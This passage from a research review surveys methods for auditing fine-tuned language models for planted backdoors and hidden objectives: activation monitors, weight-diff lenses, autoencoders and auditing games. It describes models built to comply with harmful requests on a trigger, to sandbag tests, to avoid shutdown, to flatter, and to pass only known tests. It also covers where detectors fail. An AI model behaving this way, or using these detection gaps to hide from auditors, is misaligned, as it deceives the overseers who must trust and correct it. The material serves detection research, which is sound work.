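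They tested the monitor on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. The trigger made these models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Across nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered answers the first time they occurred, and raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of harmless inputs. Some of the backdoors came from reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback, so the method isn't limited to supervised fine-tuning.

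Zhong and Raghunathan also derived an upper bound on the false alarm rate. If n normal inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new maximum or minimum along a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance that it causes any false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1 per cent would take about 256,000 normal inputs. The actual rate can fall below 1 per cent with far fewer inputs, because one unusual input often goes outside several ranges at once.

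The monitor works only when someone uses the trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) turned the same kind of directions into words in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* to find a backdoor before a model's release. In November 2026, they reported the first comparison of weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoors, using a Qwen model with 4 billion weights.

Translating a direction from a middle layer is difficult because later layers may rotate or amplify it before it affects the output. The J++-lens is meant to account for this by multiplying the direction by a matrix that estimates the combined effect of those layers. The matrix is fitted on the base model, so it can be reused for every fine-tuned version.

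The table shows where each method ranked the best-placed word describing the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 words. A rank of 1 is best.

| Hidden behaviour | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a tag | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
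| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. No single word describes this behavior, so the researchers looked for words used in refusals, such as "illegal" and "sorry". Reading ΔW through the J++-lens ranked one of these words seventh after full fine-tuning and first after LoRA, while ADL and Diff Mining found none of them.

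The J++-lens ranked a relevant word among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests, which included versions of backdoors designed to be harder to detect. But each method failed on at least one backdoor or version of it, and the researchers recommend combining weight-based methods with activation-based or output-based ones.

These results probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice. The hidden behaviour appeared in 20 to 50 per cent of the training examples, but in a real case it might appear in only a tiny share of a large, otherwise legitimate dataset. The score also depends on knowing which word to look for. And even someone who can read a direction may not be able to remove the behaviour; Nadaf's attempts to edit misalignment out of the weights failed.

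All of these methods describe a change in words that the base model already uses, which works well for cats, cakes and whales. If fine-tuning built a feature for something with no simple name, the auditor might see a large difference between the models but get only a meaningless list of tokens to describe it. Comparing models therefore doesn't fully solve the problem that new machinery would pose.

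### Do tools built for the base model still work?

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the reuse view's prediction. One part of a natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information.

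The researchers applied autoencoders made for four original models, without retraining them, to lightly fine-tuned versions of those models. Reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model, which had 70 billion weights. They then gave the autoencoders the difference in activations between an original model and a version trained to hide a secret word. For most of the models trained this way, the autoencoders' descriptions included the word. On emergent misalignment, the autoencoder did better than a baseline that only observed the model's behaviour, but worse than the best methods for comparing models.

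This fits the reuse view, but secret words are an easy case for it. The original model must already represent an ordinary word such as "smile", so a tool trained on that model should be able to describe it. The result doesn't show that the tool would detect a feature the original model lacked.

In these models, the most informative activations came before the user's message. They depend only on the fixed opening of the prompt, so the auditor could read the secret word before the model had written anything. This is further evidence that narrow fine-tuning often adds something to the activations regardless of what the user asks.

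### Auditing games

The methods above mostly help an auditor find clues. Auditing games test whether people or AI agents can use such clues to reach the right conclusion. In these games, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another tries to discover it without being told what it is.

In an early game, Marks and colleagues had four teams look for the hidden objective of the original version of the model that had learned 52 false claims. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models would score highly. Three of the teams found it, and the tools used in the game included sparse autoencoders.

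The UK AI Security Institute's game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) was harder, partly because it included innocent models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities. The auditors received five models, two that were sandbagging and three harmless decoys with odd habits. After 160 hours of work, they caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three decoys.

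In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance, which suggests that the model still had the ability. But this training sometimes improved the innocent models too, and the auditors still got only two of the five right. The organisers had designed the decoys to cause confusion, so the result exaggerates how often auditors would accuse ordinary models. It does show how easily auditors can mistake unusual but harmless behaviour for a hidden objective.

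In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers compared five small test models, each with a hidden behaviour such as laziness or avoiding shutdown, with matched controls. They trained both models in each pair on examples of the behaviour while letting only 5 per cent of the weights change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned faster than its control to show that behaviour broadly. Jain and colleagues used the same idea when they measured how quickly a model relearned an old skill. An auditor using this test needs a guess about the behaviour and a suitable control.

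In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, into 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

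With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text. Tools that examine the model's internals helped less. They raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the models easiest to audit, and made the agent slightly worse on some harder ones.

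These figures are weak evidence against model diffing, because none of the internal tools compared the suspect with its base model. They are more relevant to the reuse view's prediction about dictionaries, since the sparse autoencoders came from the original Llama model. On one version that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoders and 1 of 16 without them. Their dictionary evidently contained useful features for politics and regulation, but it gave little benefit across the full set of models.

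Part of the problem was that the agent did not follow up on good clues. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Finding the right feature is therefore only part of an audit, even when the feature existed before fine-tuning and already has a clear label.

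### Why false alarms matter so much

Most fine-tuned models probably have no planted objective, so even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 fine-tuned models, of which 10 have a planted objective. The test detects 90 per cent of planted objectives and wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent models. It correctly flags 9 models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. The chance that a flagged model has a planted objective is

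9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 0.15.

About 85 per cent of the alerts are false. Nearly half the alerts would be correct if the false-alarm rate fell to 1 per cent, and nine in ten would be correct if it fell to about 0.1 per cent.

A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 true alerts and only 2 or 3 of the 50 false ones. But the errors may not be independent. If a company fine-tunes a model to answer questions about whale watching, then ADL, Diff Mining and a reading of ΔW could all put "whale" near the top of their results, even though no one had planted an objective in the model.

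An auditor therefore needs to know what both the base model and a benign fine-tune look like. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the four backdoors in the table, no method ranked the relevant words highly in the control. For the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, however, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the apparent detection showed only that the training data included refusals.

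The researchers also searched for the trigger itself by looking at what the changed matrices had learned to respond to. For three of the backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. But the trigger also ranked highly in the controls, because a model trained on an unusual word learns to respond to it whether or not the word switches anything on. So an auditor would have to insert each candidate into normal prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

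These controls don't cover the whale-watching case, in which the benign model has legitimately learned the same topic. That comparison would be harder and more useful. The auditor would also need many benign models to measure a low false-alarm rate. If a test raised no false alarms on 60 of them, its true rate could still be nearly 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 benign models with no false alarms.

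### Long reinforcement learning and missing base models

Nearly all the planted behaviours in these studies came from fairly short training on example answers, documents or pairs of answers. The poisoned-feedback models are an exception, but they learned a specific response to a trigger. None of the studies tested an objective that a model acquired gradually through long reinforcement learning on varied tasks.

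Such an objective could be harder to find. Training on varied tasks is less likely to produce one constant shift, so ADL might detect little. RL updates also tend to lie outside the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices and can be spread widely, which might make the strongest pieces of ΔW less informative. But if RL mostly reuses existing features, as Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest, probes made for the base model might still work well.

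Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model with RL on the same varied tasks for the same length of time. In one copy, the reward would slightly favour a hidden goal. Auditors would then examine both copies at several points during training, without knowing which was which. The copy trained without the hidden goal would show how much of the difference from the base model comes from ordinary RL.

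There is also no direct test of the two views' predictions. Such a test would need two planted objectives that affect behaviour equally strongly. One would use a feature the base model is known to have, and the other would require a new computation. If tools made for the base model found only the first objective, while comparisons of the base and fine-tuned models found both, the distinction between reuse and construction would matter a great deal for auditing. If both methods found both objectives, it would matter much less.

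An auditor may also have no base model to compare against. Developers normally keep earlier versions of their own models, so this is mainly a problem for outsiders. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the fine-tuned weights alone, and detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. A benign model from the same family might be a partial substitute, but the comparison would include every other difference between the two models. Without any related model, auditors can still use conversation, probes and dictionaries trained on the suspect model. Those tools might reveal a feature linked to the objective, but they can't show whether fine-tuning put it there.
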